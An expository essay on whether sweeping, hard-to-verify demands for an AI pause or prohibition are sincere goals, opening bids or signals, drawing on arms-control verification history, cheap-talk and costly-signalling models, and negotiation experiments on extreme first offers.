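# Maximal and Unverifiable Demands for AI Safety or a Pause as Negotiating Positions

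## What makes a demand maximal, unverifiable or a signal

Governments, companies and campaigners sometimes demand far more than others will grant, and sometimes on terms that nobody could verify. Diplomats have argued over such demands since the first plans for nuclear disarmament in the 1940s. Since 2023 the same argument has spread to artificial intelligence, where some scientists and campaigners want the world to stop building more powerful systems. A demand like this may be meant literally, as an opening bid, or as a message to people outside the negotiation, and it is rarely clear from the wording alone which is intended.

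On 29 September 2026, a group of civil society organisations demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories want governments to impose the moratorium and begin negotiating a binding treaty, companies to stop developing and selling frontier AI at once, and investors to withhold funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met, including independent certification of models before release, and civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives.

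People with different plans could support such a halt. Some would mean it as an offer, because they want the halt and would sign an agreement immediately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes its position this way. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It has since published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), built around a coalition led by the United States and China, and it warns that the halt could last decades.

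Others would mean the same words as an opening bid. They would settle for mandatory testing, so they ask for a full stop and expect to come down. A commenter under the forum post *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* gave a climate example: the protest movement Extinction Rebellion called for net-zero emissions in the UK by 2025, and the commenter credits such rhetoric with bringing the milder target of 2050 into the mainstream. That is a claim about cause, and the order of events doesn't establish it. (Nor need Extinction Rebellion have planned to settle for less. One group's sincere demand can serve as the opening bid for another group's compromise.)

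A call for a halt can also be a message to people who have no power to grant it. In October 2025 scientists, faith leaders and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the preamble, which gives the aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush. Common knowledge means that each person knows something and knows that the others know it too. The statement can achieve this aim even if no laboratory stops work, for example by showing a legislator who has worried in private that others share her concern.

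A demand can also serve more than one purpose. MIRI says it means its demand, and in the same document it welcomes having strong measures "in play, in the Overton window", the range of policies people treat as fit for serious discussion.

### Maximal demands and their audiences

A maximal demand is at or near the most a proposer could ask, well beyond what anyone expects the other side to accept. Whether a demand is maximal therefore depends on when it is made and to whom. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty, signed by every UN member state, that would bar the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless somebody can guarantee their safety. One of its tests for "more powerful" is whether training a model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total calculation involved. In early 2023, stopping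 at GPT-4 would have held the industry roughly where it was. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6 Astra, and the same limit had become a larger demand because it would have barred companies from retraining models they were already selling.

Signalling is acting or speaking to change what an audience believes about one's aims or resolve. The audience may be the domestic public, legislators, allies, investors, employees, or the rival in the negotiation. Cheap talk is a statement that places no burden on its speaker, so sincere and insincere speakers can make it equally easily. A costly signal is an act or commitment that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate. Game theorists have built models on this difference.

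Audiences also misunderstand demands. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter repeatedly proposes a mutual, monitored pause between America and China, but the opponent each time hears a proposal that America stop alone. The supporter insists that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and quotes PauseAI to that effect. The complaint is fair, though PauseAI's own wording gives some support to the opponent's reading. Its October 2024 proposal says that countries cannot be expected to hold back for long unless others do the same, but it opens with the line that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States.

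### Pause, prohibition and slowdown

In public debate, "pause" can mean several things that would require very different actions. Strictly, a pause is a temporary stop to training AI systems above a stated level. One example is the open letter of March 2023, recalled in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, which asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Another is the "hardwired pause" that more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026, under which manufacturers would, for perhaps ten years, make only chips that can run existing models but not train new ones.

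A prohibition is a stop that lasts until stated conditions are met, however long that takes. The statement signed in October 2025, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets two conditions: broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. On this definition, the moratorium of September 2026 and PauseAI's proposal are also prohibitions, despite PauseAI's name. PauseAI wants the stop to last until people know how to build such systems safely. It accepts that they may never find out, and says that in that case nobody should ever train them.

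A slowdown, which AI companies tend to call pacing, limits how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slowdown coordinated among leading companies and governments, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

Asking for the ability to pause AI development is a smaller demand than asking for a pause. Despite its headline, Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as favouring only having "the option" of a slowdown or a temporary stop. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary.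 Alongside its main demand, MIRI also asks for an "off-switch", meaning controls and procedures that governments and laboratories would set up in advance so that they could halt dangerous development later.

These differences determine what an inspector would have to check. Under a pause, the inspector looks for training above the limit. A prohibition also requires someone with the authority to judge whether the conditions for lifting it have been met. "Strong public buy-in" has no standard measure, so a government that disliked the judgement could dispute it for years. A slowdown requires an agreed measure of speed.

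### How one party checks another

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Most of the practical experience comes from nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, which Woolf (2011) described for the US Congress in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Verification starts with drafting, because the text has to distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden before anyone can look for either. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft counts 124 definitions in START I, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces.

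Under START, each side declared the numbers and locations of its weapons in a database it gave the other, and then sent notices when it moved them. Each side also monitored the other from outside its territory with satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which it would have run anyway for ordinary intelligence. Inspectors could visit a deployed missile at short notice to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the database listed. These measures strengthen one another because a declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove, and a cheat who hides a missile from satellites must also keep it out of the records and away from any site that inspectors might visit.

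Woolf is blunt that no treaty is "100% verifiable". Governments ask instead to detect violations in time to respond. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. The Reagan administration's standard of "effective" verification also covered violations that carried no military risk but might call for a political response. Woolf adds that officials defending a treaty before the Senate made the two standards sound much alike. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines verification as adequate if it convinces the signatories that others cannot cheat to military advantage and escape discovery until it is too late. By that definition, adequacy depends partly on the signatories, since a suspicious government needs more convincing than a trusting one.

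SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed during the Cold War that how much checking is enough is a political question. Deciding whether an ambiguous satellite picture amounts to a violation, and what to do if it does, is also political. Ifft thinks verification regimes are probably weakest at responding effectively to violations.

The same scheme broadly applies to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys many methods in which one party makes a claim about its AI activities and gives another party enough access to confirm it, for example by letting inspectors count the chips at a site.

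A demand without a way to check compliance gives an honest recipient a reason to refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that the inability to detect cheating may itself create an incentive to cheat. A proposer who privately hopes for a refusal can therefore leave out the checks and rely on the other side's caution to produce one. The proposal would look the same if the proposer were careless or had not yet worked out the checks.

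### Uncheckable, or only unplanned

A demand is unverifiable if no available means would detect cheating in time to respond. This depends on what means exist, so a proposer's silence about inspection doesn't make a demand unverifiable. The October 2025 call is a single sentence with no inspection scheme, but other people can supply one, and some have tried. PauseAI lists methods for verifying its own proposal, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, data centre inspections and incentives for whistleblowers. The list doesn't show that these methods would work, but critics can assess each one.

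Some restrictions seem impossible to verify with any known method. Members of the group behind the hardwired pause concede, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that a person training a small AI model on one computer may be impossible to detect. But they estimate that training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and the evader would have to pass this off as ordinary commercial use the whole time. They are arguing for their own plan, so the estimate deserves some caution, but the contrast in scale is hard to dispute. A ban on training far beyond the present frontier may therefore be verifiable, even though a ban on all AI training is not. That boundary can also move. PauseAI expects falling costs to bring the price of potentially superintelligent models down to a few thousand dollars,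 and inspectors could then no longer enforce a limit that they could police today.

Sometimes a limit is hard to verify because of how it was drafted. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but it contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted, and each side declared its own number. The limit applied on only one day, 31 December 2012, so Woolf points out that there was nothing to violate before then. Both governments had run START for years and knew how to write a treaty that could be checked. Proposals to restrict AI research currently have a similar gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how inspectors might police such a rule but deliberately leaves open which research it would cover.

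### Extreme, uncheckable and insincere are separate charges

A demand can be extreme without being a bluff, or lack inspectors without being a trick, though critics often run these charges together. The Moscow Treaty was modest and unverifiable, but Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, explained that it left out checks because neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that wrote down reductions both had already announced. MIRI's proposed shutdown is about as extreme as a demand can be, but it includes inspectors and draft conditions for lifting the restrictions. MIRI says it rejects the usual political trading because it fears that compromise would weaken strong legislation until it was useless.

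A modest request can also be empty. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for safety testing, shared standards and a possible new institution under the United Nations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The text binds nobody and sets no technical thresholds, so a prime minister could sign it whether they intended to pay for such an institution or only wanted a good headline. Nothing suggests that any of the 22 was insincere, but their signatures are little evidence either way.

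*Diplomatic Negotiation* discusses the 1964 work of Fred Iklé, who observed that states sometimes negotiate to gain time to prepare for war, or to avoid any outcome. A state with either aim probably hides it better with a reasonable-looking proposal than with an outrageous one, because the other side will keep talking only while it thinks the talks might lead to an agreement.

### Four questions for each case

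Since the text of a demand reveals so little, the evidence has to come from around it. Four questions bring most of it out:

1. Who was listening?
2. Could anyone have checked compliance?
3. What did the proposer pay to make the demand?
4. What did the proposer do when the other side moved towards yes?

Some proposers say who their audience is. MIRI names policymakers and their staff as its main audience, followed by policy advisers, the general public and technically trained readers. When a proposer doesn't name an audience, the venue and timing of the demand can suggest one.

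The third question is whether a demand is cheap talk or a costly signal. The answer depends on the setting, because the same demand can hurt its maker in one place and help it in another. MIRI expects that blunt language may get it "discounted or uninvited" in the short term, which is a real disadvantage for a group that wants to reach policymakers. The effect on companies is less clear. Channels TV reports that people in the industry and the White House accuse Anthropic of using safety to slow its rivals. If they are right, asking for a slowdown does Anthropic little harm and might benefit it. The accusation is also cheap talk, and some of the accusers compete with Anthropic. A company that stopped its own training while its rivals carried on would be much harder to suspect of this motive.

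The fourth question gets closest to intent. The best evidence is a private record from before the reply arrived, such as a memorandum on what to do if the other side accepts. Interviews come next, but they are weaker because people recall a negotiation already knowing how it ended. The third source is conduct after the reply. A sincere proposer who hears "yes, on these terms" tends to work on the terms, whereas one who wanted a refusal may add a condition or change the subject. But a sincere proposer may also raise a new objection, because acceptance makes it study its own plan more closely and it may find a problem it had no reason to look for earlier.

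People who sign the same demand may also want different things from it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several of the personal comments that accompanied the employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines saw the main value in shared awareness of the need to coordinate.

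Often the other side never moves, which leaves the fourth question unanswered. Nautilus reports that, as of November 2026, the governments of the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation, so the people demanding a worldwide halt have not yet had to show how they would respond if their demand were accepted.

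## Why propose something expected to be refused

A government that proposes a treaty usually wants the other side to sign it, but a refusal can also be useful. Suppose a defence minister can propose either a modest limit on missiles, which the rival would probably accept, or the abolition of all missiles, which it would almost certainly reject. The modest limit is the better choice if she wants fewer missiles soon. But she might propose abolition because she wants to keep building missiles without taking the blame, and the rival's refusal would give her a reason to continue. She might also propose it because she believes in abolition and thinks it is worth asking for even if the rival refuses.

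### What a refusal is worth

Much of the value of proposing something expected to be refused is domestic. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with a foreign government and with the legislators, ministries and voters whose support they need. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

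A proposal the rival can't accept may still be popular in the proposer's own country. Suppose a president faces a peace movement that wants disarmament and a defence ministry that wants no concessions. A sweeping disarmament plan may satisfy both, since the movement supports it and the ministry expects the rival to reject it. Domestic opposition can also improve her bargaining position abroad. If her legislature won't ratify a less favourable deal, she can tell the rival so and hold out for better terms. But the rival knows that she would be tempted to say this even if it weren't true, and the talks are more likely to fail when each side has few deals it could ratify.

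When talks fail, each side wants outsiders to blame the other. Allies reluctant to host new weapons, or legislators about to cut the defence budget, are easier to persuade once the rival has rejected an offer that sounded generous. Because the offer only has to sound generous to people who haven't studied it, the proposer can put the unacceptable condition in a clause that few of them will read. Historians of disarmament call such a clause a joker.

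A proposer who wants delay would instead prefer a noncommittal answer. A country that is behind in a technology would like the leader to pause while it catches up, and long talks about an ambitious plan may slow the leader somewhat if it holds back to avoid spoiling them. A clear refusal ends that benefit, and a quick acceptance with inspectors might too.

The leading country may want to freeze the race while it is ahead. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, the United States has pushed for arms control treaties that lock in its advantages. A ban on training AI systems beyond the current frontier would protect the leader from being overtaken and give other countries time to catch up, so it could suit both. A country can propose such a ban for selfish reasons and still sincerely want it, and the ban may still be a good idea.

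### The acceptance threshold

A simple calculation shows how these gains affect the answer a proposer hopes to hear. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let B be the proposer's gain if both sides keep the deal, L its loss if the rival signs and then cheats, and q the chance that the rival complies. Let S be the gain from being refused, such as applause at home or blame for the rival. Acceptance is then worth qB − (1 − q)L on average, and it beats refusal when

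qB − (1 − q)L > S, which is the same as q > (S + L)/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. With B = 10 and L = 20, it is 0.73 if S = 2 and 0.93 if S = 8. A proposer who thinks the rival is 80% likely to comply would want the proposal accepted if S = 2 and refused if S = 8, even though the treaty and the rival are the same in both cases.

Better verification lowers L, because inspectors who catch cheating early reduce the damage it does, and raises q, because a rival who expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. The table shows how the threshold changes if inspection cuts L from 20 to 5.

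| Gain from refusal | Threshold with L = 20 | Threshold with L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| S = 2 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| S = 8 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Inspection makes a large difference to a proposer who gains little from refusal, but the difference shrinks as the audience rewards refusal more. Once S is as large as B, the proposer never does better from acceptance, even if the rival is certain to comply. S is the gain from refusal compared with having neither a deal nor an audience to impress, so it falls if the audience loses interest in failed proposals. B rises if the audience cheers a signed treaty. Either change lowers the threshold.

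A proposer that prefers refusal doesn't necessarily benefit from it and may simply fear being cheated. In the row for S = 0, the proposer gains nothing from being refused, but with weak verification it would still prefer refusal unless it thought compliance was at least 67% likely.

A proposer who prefers refusal also risks acceptance. Take q = 0.5 and L = 20, so that acceptance is worth −5. If refusal is worth S = 2, the proposal is worth making only when the chance of acceptance is below 2/7, or about 29%. If S = 8, the limit is 8/13, or about 62%. Such a proposer has a reason to enlarge the demand until refusal is nearly certain, while a proposer who wants a deal has a reason to trim it. Changes between drafts may therefore be better evidence of what the proposer wants than the opening speech.

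### Inspection that exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom agree to limit arms because inspections can expose more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or what other forces the country has. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state that intends to comply could ease that fear by allowing inspections.

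Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret build-up succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then knows about it. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The chance that the cheating comes to light is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), and the arming state can be trusted to keep a deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))R ≥ λG − k.

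R is the most the deal can offer it for complying, G is how much more it would get from a successful build-up than from being punished, and k is the cost of trying. R and G come a period later, so both are discounted to present value. The left side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

This inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They also derive a maximum, the security requirement, above which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring suits both sides, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

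The size of a demand affects the minimum monitoring an agreement needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because cheating on a limit of zero would shift the balance of power further. A proposer who demands complete abolition instead of a limit therefore increases both the inspection required and the chance that the rival will find it intolerable, whether or not the proposer intends this.

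Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspection, since these ships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected because the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers also worried that France would then see how little Britain's promise of protection against Germany was worth. An outsider could easily have mistaken this effort to hide weakness for a plan to cheat.

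By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mistook Iraq's refusals for evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. The claim about the war is hard to test, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger that inspectors posed to the regime.

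Either side can use the trade-off to hide its strategy behind a respectable reason. A government that wants no deal can demand inspections so intrusive that its rival has to refuse, then cite the refusal as a sign of guilt. The less a government has to hide, the less it risks by making this demand. President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of the 1950s would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. According to War on the Rocks, Washington stood to gain an intelligence windfall if Moscow accepted the plan and a propaganda victory if it refused.

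A government that means to cheat can call the inspectors spies and keep them out, or it can propose a deal without inspection and blame its rival for refusing. To outsiders, it may look exactly like a government that has nothing banned but has plenty of other secrets to protect.

The parties' response to the objection is better evidence of their motives. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, Washington asked for inspections "anytime anywhere" and Moscow refused. American officials later concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit sensitive American factories. When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans narrowed their demand to access to one production site. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing details of the other missiles. A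 party that wants only to catch cheating should be willing to offer an arrangement like this, and the other party should welcome it if its only objection is the loss of secrets.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Even a state with nothing to hide may refuse this. Iraq, for example, had reason to distrust the United Nations inspectors, so its rejection of a neutral body didn't show that it was hiding weapons.

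The trade-off seems likely to be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and look like nothing in civilian use, with cyber weapons, which are small and hard to tell apart from civilian technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may learn how the company builds its models.

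In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say a rival inspecting a country's AI systems has to be satisfied that the ones it knows about follow the rules and that there are no powerful ones it doesn't know about. They think ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

### What a rival can learn from words

Cheap talk, which carries no direct penalty for the speaker, can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action then affects both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only a range within which the truth lies. A government that would secretly settle for 340 missiles might say "a few hundred", and its rival could believe it. The closer the two sides' interests, the more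 precise the message can be.

Cheap talk conveys no information when the two sides' interests are sufficiently opposed. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the case of a sender who wants the same response whatever the truth is. A government that wants to look peaceful will announce its hope for a world without weapons whether or not it plans to build more, so the rival learns nothing from the announcement. Wolitzky also notes that any cheap talk game has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. If the rival ignores every proposal, the proposer has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the rival is then right to ignore them.

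Most public demands have at least two audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how one audience affects what a speaker can credibly tell the other. In the model, the speaker's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences, so a public statement is honest only if telling the truth gives the speaker at least as high a total payoff as lying, whatever the truth is.

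Suppose a government is privately either flexible or firm. Telling its rival the truth is worth 3 to it in either case, because that avoids wasted talks, so it can be honest in private. But its voters admire firmness, so a flexible government loses 5 if it admits the truth to them, and a firm one gains 5. Public honesty would therefore give a flexible government 3 − 5 = −2, so it pretends to be firm, and the rival stops believing any public claim of firmness. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They mention treaty negotiations as a likely example, where making every statement public might leave only "vacuous posturing".

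If the voters would take away only 2, honesty in public would be worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the flexible government, so it would tell everyone the truth. The rival's presence would then keep the government honest with its own voters. Public statements can be credible when no private one would be. A campaigner may be tempted to tell legislators that a demand is only an opening bid and supporters that it is not negotiable, but she can't say both to both groups at once. A private assurance is therefore not necessarily more honest than a public demand.

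A coalition leader may do better to stay vague about whether a demand is a real goal or a bargaining chip. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and keeps both in the firm by not hinting at who will get it. Similarly, a coalition can include both people who want a total ban and people who want a bargaining chip, as long as nobody asks its leaders which of the two the demand is meant to be.

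The rival, for its part, has to decide how much a proposal should change its mind. Suppose it begins by thinking there is a 0.3 chance that the proposer is sincere. If sincere and insincere proposers make the same demand equally often, hearing it leaves the estimate at 0.3. Now suppose that 60% of sincere proposers would add an offer of inspection, but only 10% of insincere ones would. After such an offer, the chance that the proposer is sincere is

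(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.25 = 0.72.

Leaving out an offer of inspection is also evidence. It lowers the estimate to 0.12/0.75 = 0.16, provided the rival had reason to expect an offer. A campaign group with no data centres shouldn't lose credibility for not offering inspection.

The estimate rises to 0.72 only because insincere parties are reluctant to make the offer. If they learn that the rival always turns inspectors away, they risk little by making it. If half of them start making it, the estimate after an offer falls to 0.18/0.53 = 0.34, barely above the original estimate. An offer to be inspected first, without waiting for the rival to agree, is harder to fake.

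### Paying to be believed

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can back up a claim. She can sink costs by spending money now, for example by mobilising troops, or she can tie her hands by making a public commitment that her own citizens will punish her for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment "audience costs". In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

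The earlier *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation goes on, which lets each leader learn what the other really prefers. By the same logic, a president who swears to accept nothing short of abolition becomes more believable but makes compromise harder. If she hoped for a refusal all along, the oath gives her an excuse to reject a reasonable counter-offer.

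The evidence for audience costs is disputed. Critics who searched historical crises found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also found that people's concern for national honour hardly depended on whether the leader had made an explicit threat. Other research suggests that most autocrats can generate audience costs about as well as democratic leaders, since the elites around them can punish failure too. All this work concerns threats, whereas a leader who demands abolition and settles for a limit has reached an agreement, which may please her voters.

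Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended Fearon's two signaling mechanisms to four by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct can change it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Effect of later conduct | Examples in the CSET brief |
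|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Breaking the promise brings on the cost | Public commitments to test AI models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Licensing and registration rules; large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

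A government that demands a worldwide pause would tie its hands a little by giving a speech at the United Nations. Setting up a system to account for the chips in its own data centres, before anyone else agreed to, would cost more and make the government easier to inspect later. A company can signal by giving up business. According to the CSET brief, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product was an installment cost.

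Patell and Guest doubt that costs like these would deter an insincere party when the prize is large enough. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. A state planning to destroy its rivals would gain even more than a restrained one from being left alone in the meantime, so it would accept any sunk cost or installment cost that a restrained state would accept, and wait. The same reasoning applies to a state that proposes a pause intending to break it at a favourable moment.

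Patell and Guest also have doubts about tying hands. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and other states would have little power to punish a country that had outgrown them all. They think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets that a state places in escrow and loses if it breaks its word. But the deposit would have to outweigh the gains from cheating, and even an enormous sum today might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI.

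Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is the hardest version of the problem. If rivals doubt that such a decisive lead is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, they may need only modest reassurance. Less is also at stake in a proposal to slow AI development for a year than in permanent dominance, so rivals may still learn something about the proposer from the ordinary sacrifices it accepts.

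The audience may also misread the cost of a signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A firm that delays a model because it is short of chips could get credit for restraint, while observers could suspect that a firm delaying for safety had a model that wasn't ready.

### Proposers who disagree among themselves

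In all these models, the proposer is one mind with settled aims. But governments and campaigns are made up of people who disagree, and one person can want two things at once. A campaigner may sincerely hope for a ban and also know that each refusal brings in members and donations. B and S are then both positive for her, and she may never have had to decide which is larger.

Aims also change during talks. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, in which a leader's honest signal is weak evidence of what her successor will want, or of what she herself will want once she has more power. But according to a summary on New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) shows how the uncertainty that comes with a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

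Disagreement inside a government is harder to fit into the calculation. Suppose two ministers both expect their country to gain B = 10 from a treaty if the rival complies and lose L = 20 if it cheats, and both put the chance of compliance at 0.8. One cares little about the propaganda value of a refusal, so her S is 2 and her threshold is 0.73. The other thinks a refusal is the best way to get a new weapon through the legislature, so his S is 8 and his threshold is 0.93. She hopes the rival will accept and he hopes it will refuse, but both vote to send the proposal, and their disagreement causes no difficulty unless the rival accepts.

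## Experiments on extreme demands and distrusted proposers

When a government makes an extreme demand, its rival may offer a partial concession or leave the talks. Voters may blame the rival for refusing, or punish their own leader for backing down. Psychologists and political scientists have tested several of these reactions separately, mostly on students, online volunteers and survey respondents. The participants seldom had much at stake and rarely had to worry that the other side would secretly break the deal.

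### Opening high

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. For instance, a buyer who hears a high asking price tends to make a higher counter-offer than she otherwise would. In three bargaining experiments reported in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal. The first offer also strongly predicted the final price. But the advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on facts inconsistent with that offer, such as what the side making it could do if the talks failed. Foreign ministries employ people to work out such alternatives before talks begin, so an opening demand probably influences an experienced delegation less.

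An extreme first offer can help the person who makes it by anchoring the negotiation, but only if the talks continue. In two experiments reported in *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012), Schweinsberg and colleagues found that extreme first offers offended recipients and led them to walk away.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what a refusal is worth. Suppose a modest opening has an 80% chance of producing a deal worth 10 to the proposer, which is 8 on average. A bolder opening would make the deal worth 12, so it pays only if the chance of a deal stays above 67%. If a refusal is itself worth 5, because it pleases voters, the bolder opening pays at any chance above 57%. (These numbers are invented.)

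*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It expressed each result as g, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. A positive g means going first, or opening ambitiously, helped the person who did it. The last column shows g after one method of correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out null ones.

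| What the studies compared | Results pooled | Average g | g after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms won by first and second movers | 80 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Size of first offer and terms won | 53 | 1.56 | 0.82 |
| Terms won by ambitious and moderate openers | 187 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Deals reached by ambitious and moderate openers | 13 | −0.42 | Little sign of bias |
| Recipient's satisfaction after ambitious and moderate openings | 41 | −0.40 | Little sign of bias |

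The evidence that ambitious first offers win better terms is weaker than the averages suggest. Fourteen of the 21 checks on results about terms pointed to publication bias, compared with one of the 14 checks on failed deals and satisfaction. After correction for this bias, only the correlation between first offers and final terms stayed reliably positive, and that could arise because stubborn negotiators both open high and hold out for more. The evidence that ambitious offers lead to failed deals and lower satisfaction is therefore stronger, although the estimate for failed deals comes from only seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations.

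Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two online experiments of their own, in which Americans played buyers. In one, 1,052 people could pay up to $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. The seller rejected every counter-offer below the opening price, for up to four rounds. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the sale of a café. Higher openings again brought higher counter-offers, apparently because they made buyers think of the property's good points. They also made buyers angry, and the anger explained why buyers expected the talks to fail and thought worse of the relationship.

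Anchoring effects shrink as negotiations become more complicated. In the pooled studies, the average effect on terms was 1.17 with one issue and 0.71 with three or more. Arms treaties cover far more than three issues, so if anchoring works on them at all, it probably works best on a single memorable number, such as a six-month pause or a ceiling on warheads.

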